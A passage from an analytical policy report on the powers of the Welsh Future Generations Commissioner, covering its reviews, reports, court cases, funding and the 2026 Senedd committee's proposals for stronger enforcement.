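Howe's only recommendation was that the government should keep improving and publish a plan, with timescales and annual reports on progress. Her report came out on 12 December 2022, and the Welsh Government (2023) responded on 17 January. It now has a Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan, which it monitors jointly with the Commissioner's office.

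The Senedd committee thought Commissioners had used the review power effectively, but the Institute of Welsh Affairs told the committee it was "unclear" whether the two reviews had led to any change. The procurement responses partly support the institute's view, since the government redirected or qualified most of Howe's recommendations. The second review had a clearer result, the improvement plan, though the plan sets out intended changes rather than completed ones.

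### Project Ynni

Walker announced his first review in July 2026. It is called Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy, and is about how Wales can move to renewable energy faster while giving communities more of the benefit. Wales is not on course to meet its target of 100 per cent renewable electricity by 2035.

The energy review's scope narrowed before the formal work began. In July, Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported that it would examine how "Welsh ministers and public bodies" plan and deliver energy policy. After consulting over the summer, Walker chose ten bodies, which do not include the Welsh Ministers. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Welcome to the review of energy policy and decision-making in Wales* lists six councils (Anglesey, Conwy, Newport, Pembrokeshire, Powys, and Rhondda Cynon Taf) and the four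 corporate joint committees. The review will look at how they use their land, buildings, planning duties, investments and purchasing power.

Because of this choice, section 22 will apply to any recommendations Walker makes to the ten bodies. If he concludes that national policy is the real obstacle, he can advise ministers of this, but they are free to ignore him.

Evidence sessions were due to begin in November 2026. Other public bodies and interested groups can contribute in February 2027, and the office plans to write up its findings between April and June. The Institute of Welsh Affairs is doing most of the research and analysis. It knows the subject well because it also helped to prepare Walker's February advice, but it is not neutral, since it has campaigned for particular energy policies.

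### The Future Generations Reports

Section 23 requires the Commissioner to publish a report before each ordinary Senedd election assessing how public bodies should improve, including how they could better safeguard future generations and take greater account of the long term. The report must also summarise the Commissioner's evidence, reviews and other work. Before publishing it, the Commissioner must consult every public body, as well as voluntary organisations, businesses, trade unions and representatives of residents in each council area.

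Howe published the first report in May 2020 and included early findings from the procurement research. Walker published the second, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), with 50 recommendations. According to its summary, public bodies must consider these, "including when they set or revise their well-being objectives". However, the Act requires bodies to take the report into account only when they set or revise those objectives.

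Recommendation 44 asked the Welsh Government to ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time. The government rejected this, arguing that ring-fencing would leave institutions less free to manage their budgets and that prevention was difficult to separate fairly from other spending. Because the recommendation did not come from a section 20 review, the government did not have to publish a reason.

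Most bodies did reply voluntarily. The Commissioner's *Cymru Can*, a July 2026 briefing for the new government, reports that 50 bodies responded. By then they had adopted 22 per cent of the recommendations and accepted another 30 per cent. It adds that they had accepted many more "in principle" and were "actively working" on them.

The previous government accepted in principle a recommendation to set budgets earlier and for several years at a time, but said that UK budgets and elections limited its ability to do so. Walker planned to ask the new government for an updated response by 1 November 2026.

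### The reporting clock

The Commissioner must publish each Future Generations Report within its reporting period. The period starts the day after the Welsh Ministers publish their future trends report and ends one year and one day before the next election.

If the next election takes place on Thursday 2 May 2030, the period ends on 1 May 2029. According to the July briefing, the report will be published "exactly a year ahead" of the election, which would be a day late. If ministers wait until their May 2027 deadline to publish the trends report, the Commissioner will have just under two years to consult everyone on the list and write the report. Under five-year Senedd terms, the minimum was about three years. Ministers can give the Commissioner more time by publishing the trends report sooner.

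Ministers can change at least this deadline without a new Act, because section 23 allows them to amend the reporting period by regulations. Hutt, however, told the Senedd committee that dealing with the effects of shorter terms might be difficult because it would need "legislative changes".

The timing gives parties a year to use the report in their manifestos. The government elected in 2030 must then take it into account when setting its objectives. Walker is unlikely to be in office to urge it to do so, because the seven-year term that began in March 2023 will end about two months before the vote.

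## Can the Act be enforced, and should the Commissioner have stronger powers?

The Commissioner cannot fine a public body, order it to do anything or block its decisions, and has no express power in the Act to take one to court. Hutt told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the Act does not give people "legally enforceable rights against public bodies", which she called an "intentional policy choice".

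Marie Brousseau-Navarro, the Deputy Commissioner, compared the commissioners in Wales for the committee. The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator who can set legal standards and check that organisations meet them. The children's and older people's commissioners are champions who protect one group of people, usually with a declaration of rights to rely on. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter who advises public bodies, much as a coach would. Walker called this "the weakest type of Commissioner role". Making the Future Generations Commissioner a champion would take more than new powers, because the Act gives future generations no rights for the Commissioner to defend.

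### In the courts

People who object to a public body's decision can ask the High Court for a judicial review, which tests only whether the decision was lawful. In 2019 campaigners tried to use the Act this way to challenge Neath Port Talbot council's closure of Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. Mrs Justice Lambert did not find their case arguable. *Hope-Bearing Legislation?* (Stokes and Smyth, 2024) reports that she described the Act as setting a high-level target duty that was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". A target duty obliges a public body to work towards something for the population as a whole, without promising it to any individual. She concluded that judicial review was "not the appropriate means of enforcing such duties".

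Three High Court judges in two cases have taken this view. The courts also did not enforce the Act in a dispute over Caerphilly council's closure of a leisure centre. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, said in a 2019 lecture that the Act was aspirational "as presently interpreted".

Those three words leave room for another interpretation, and Stokes and Smyth offer one. They argue that some parts of the Act are enforceable and others are not. Section 5(2) requires a body to take account of the five ways of working, and section 14(2) requires it to take into account the Welsh Ministers' guidance. Judges often deal with duties like these. If the law lists matters that a decision-maker must consider, and the decision-maker ignores one of them, the decision is unlawful. Caer Smyth made the same case to the Senedd committee, comparing these duties to the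 rules on environmental impact assessment, which courts have long been willing to review. (The committee's report cites section 5(3), but the list is in section 5(2).)

This is a good argument, and it can be right even if Lambert was right about the general duty. A judge who will not decide whether a council has done enough for well-being can still check whether it thought about prevention. Lambert's ruling is also a weak precedent because it decided only whether the case was arguable enough to proceed.

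Still, a claimant would have to show that a particular closure or planning decision was part of setting and pursuing well-being objectives, because the Act attaches the ways of working to that process. Winning might also achieve little, because the court would normally send the decision back. The health board in the earlier illustration could then consider prevention properly and fund the same clinics. Smyth herself told the committee that procedural duties sometimes give limited scope for judicial review.

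Nobody has yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, as Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, and others pointed out to the committee. Food Sense Wales, which campaigns on food policy, cited failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast food outlets.

### The M4 relief road

Supporters of the Act often point to the M4 relief road as proof that it can work without compulsion. The proposed 14-mile motorway would have run south of Newport, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. A planning inspector recommended building it after a long public inquiry, but in June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused. He cited the cost, but said he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the environmental damage.

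Howe had opposed the road at the inquiry, arguing that the government was misapplying the Act, and later published alternative transport proposals. It is hard to tell how much difference this made. The inspector heard her objections and still supported the road, and Drakeford also had a financial reason to reject it. She probably helped by making long-term harm a respectable ground for rejecting a popular project, but the decision depended on a First Minister who agreed with her.

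It also lasts only as long as ministers want it to. On 6 October 2026, before a major government announcement on the motorway, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", reminded them of the earlier rejection and pointed to that summer's extreme heat and wildfires (Emily Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). In a second statement that day, he called for the government's transport plans to pass a "future generations test" (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales says Welsh Government transport plans must pass*, 2026). The Act gives the Commissioner no such test to apply. Ministers must follow the sustainable development principle when they pursue their objectives, but they judge for themselves whether a road is consistent with it.

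### The call for a pause on data centres

Walker made a more sweeping request in November 2026, when he asked the Welsh Government to pause approvals of new AI data centres. He wanted national guidance and safeguards first, and decisions in line with the Act (Stephen Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). CPRW, a countryside charity, backed him. The aim was a pause until the centres' collective environmental impact could be fully assessed, according to *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026). That is a reasonable ground, because a council deciding one application is badly placed to judge the effect of all of them. Before Walker's request, ministers had "called in" one large scheme in Cardiff, taking the decision away from the council less than 24 hours before its planning committee was due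 to meet (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*), but this covered only one site. At Westminster, Andy Burnham had told a Labour MP in September that he "won't go as far as a moratorium", because data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). The Welsh Ministers did not have to follow Walker's advice or reply to it.

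### Who pays for the Commissioner

The Commissioner has about £1.6 million a year, roughly 0.005 per cent of public spending of almost £30 billion. The money comes from the Welsh Government, which is also the most powerful body the Commissioner monitors. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee contrasted this with the Auditor General, who does not depend on ministers for funding. It thought ministers' control of the Commissioner's budget could make the Commissioner less independent and the office's advice less candid.

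Formal reviews make the problem worse because they cost extra. Howe called them "expensive" and said Commissioners relied on ministers to cover the cost. The office used to build up reserves and spend them in years when it planned a review, but Walker told the committee that changes to accounting rules had ended this practice. Without reserves, the office must find the money within its ordinary budget or ask ministers for more, even when it is reviewing those ministers.

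The committee called this "unacceptable" and expected a reply from Hutt before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. The accounting change has not stopped reviews altogether, because Walker announced one, Project Ynni, three months later. But that review runs from one financial year into the next, and reserves would be most useful for reviews that do.

### Has persuasion worked?

The Auditor General's report of April 2025, *No time to lose*, is the best independent evidence on the Act's first decade. The BBC reported that the auditors warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change". Walker told the BBC that he too was "frustrated at progress".

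The Welsh Government's replies to the report's four recommendations are also evidence of how much persuasion can achieve. The government accepted three "in principle". One of these asked it to set a scope and timetable for its own evaluation of the Act, but it postponed any decision until after the May 2026 election, saying it could not commit its successor.

The government rejected the fourth recommendation, which was about spending on prevention. Crompton, the Auditor General, had noted the Commissioner's proposal to ring-fence such spending and asked ministers to explore "other, complementary" methods, including finding out how much public bodies already invest in prevention and learning from work outside Wales. The government replied mainly with its objections to ring-fencing, which don't justify refusing to measure existing spending. The Senedd committee asked the next government to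 reconsider.

Evidence to the committee suggested that public bodies are better at following the Act's procedures than at changing what they do. Public Health Wales asked whether the requirements had made bodies think about long-term outcomes or had merely added reports while the focus stayed on short-term performance. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, said that bodies met the reporting requirements but the reports were often ignored.

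This record weakens the claim that encouragement is enough, but it does not show that enforcement would work better. A court can make a council publish a missing statement or reconsider a decision, but it cannot easily give the council a three-year budget or make its managers read their own reports. Wrexham University and others argued that the main obstacles were operational, and this evidence gives that view some support.

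### The case for stronger powers

Wales Environment Link accepted that advice and guidance had been important in the first years, while public bodies were getting used to their duties, but argued that "this must now change to ensure progress". Ten years is long enough for a body to learn what the law requires. One that still ignores its duties is more likely to be unwilling than confused, and more advice will probably not help.

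The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents organisations that would face any new sanctions, made a similar complaint. It said the Act had no obvious tools for testing whether decisions were advancing the well-being goals and set out no consequences if they were not. Participants in the committee's public engagement were frustrated that the Act had not improved things they cared about, such as housing, polluted rivers and declining town centres. The committee feared that this lack of accountability would damage public trust.

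The proposals varied widely in strength. The campaign Climate Cymru and the charity Race Equality First wanted the Commissioner to be able to start legal proceedings if a body made a decision that went against the Act's principles and goals and was taking no reasonable steps to correct it. Other suggestions were to refer breaches to an independent process led by an ombudsman, or to let the Commissioner issue directives to bodies that failed to comply.

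Howe's proposal was much narrower. She wanted Commissioners to have a formal way to follow up their reviews with public bodies, and the right to apply to a court if a body failed to comply with the requirements of a review. This is easier to defend than a general right to sue. In the Neath Port Talbot case, Lambert objected to the nature of the duty, not to the people trying to enforce it, so a Commissioner who sued over the well-being goals could fail for the same reason as the school's campaigners.

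A review produces specific recommendations to a named body, so a judge can establish whether that body has published a response or done what it agreed to do. The main weakness of Howe's plan is that section 22 would still let the body choose an alternative course of action, and a court could hold the body to its response but could not require the response to be a good one.

### The case for the present model

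Davidson told the committee that she saw the Act as a "constitutional framework" and opposed adding individual penalties, although she agreed that Commissioners could use their review powers more. Crompton also preferred encouraging cultural change to strengthening enforcement, even though his report had found the results inadequate. Howe did too, apart from her few amendments.

The Welsh NHS Confederation, Sumina Azam of Public Health Wales and Fen Turner of Natural Resources Wales all supported the existing approach. Supporters worried that stricter enforcement would replace collaboration with "compliance". A health board that now tells the Commissioner's staff about its difficulties might consult its lawyers first if the same staff could later take it to court. Because each body sets its own objectives, it might also choose less ambitious ones that are easier to meet. These organisations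 have an interest in avoiding sanctions, but the risk could still be real.

Suzanna Nesom of the University of York and Eleanor MacKillop of the Wales Centre for Public Policy cited Israel as a warning to the committee. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, and its commissioner had considerable powers, including the ability to delay legislation, but the post lasted for a single term. Stokes and Smyth note that Hungary's commissioner for future generations, created in 2007, also lost its separate office when the country merged its ombudsmen.

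The Israeli case is a good reason not to give a Commissioner power over a legislature that can abolish the post. It is less relevant to Howe's proposal, under which a judge would decide and the Senedd's business would not be interrupted. The Welsh post's weakness may have helped it survive, but survival is a modest achievement for an office meant to change how governments behave.

Walker took a position between the two camps. He told the committee that the Act drives "positive behaviours, innovation and shared responsibility" instead of relying on sanctions, and that any new enforcement mechanism should protect this approach.

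### What the Senedd committee recommended

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee found opinion "fairly evenly split". Its members included Antoniw, who had asked for a "power of intervention" in 2014. They chose what they called an evolutionary approach, because they thought that much stronger enforcement could harm the relationship between the Commissioner and public bodies. Three of their recommendations in March 2026 bear directly on the office's powers:

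- Recommendation 1: the next government must carry out a rapid review of the Act and settle what to change in the law, in policy and in guidance. It should submit draft findings by June 2027, so that the changes can take effect before the 2030 election.
- Recommendation 7: the next government should strengthen accountability and "consider" letting the Commissioner start legal challenges to decisions "deemed contrary to the principles and goals of the Act".
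- Recommendation 8: the outgoing government must solve the problem with reserves. Its successor should consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, with the legal changes complete by early 2029 so that they apply to the next holder of the post.

Recommendation 7 is bolder than Howe's proposal but less well designed. It does not specify who would do the deeming, and the Commissioner might gain a right to bring cases that judges would reject unless the Senedd also made the Act's duties more precise. Recommendation 8 addresses an existing problem by stopping ministers from choosing and paying the person who reviews them, though it would not give the Commissioner any power over public bodies.

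The last government showed little interest in stronger powers. Hutt told the committee in December 2025 that she saw no need for further changes to enforcement, and one of her officials confirmed that the government had not considered the suggestions made to the inquiry. Hutt accepted that a later evaluation could look at them, and that funding for reviews might need adjusting.

Rhun ap Iorwerth, the leader of Plaid Cymru, formed a new government after the May 2026 election. According to the news site Wales247, Walker welcomed its early plans to write a food strategy for Wales, bring more renewable energy into Welsh ownership and set demanding targets for restoring nature, all of which reflected his office's recommendations. He also called for a Committee for the Future. None of the plans he welcomed would change the Commissioner's powers or funding, but a Plaid Cymru member, Sioned Williams,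 sat on the committee that proposed such changes.
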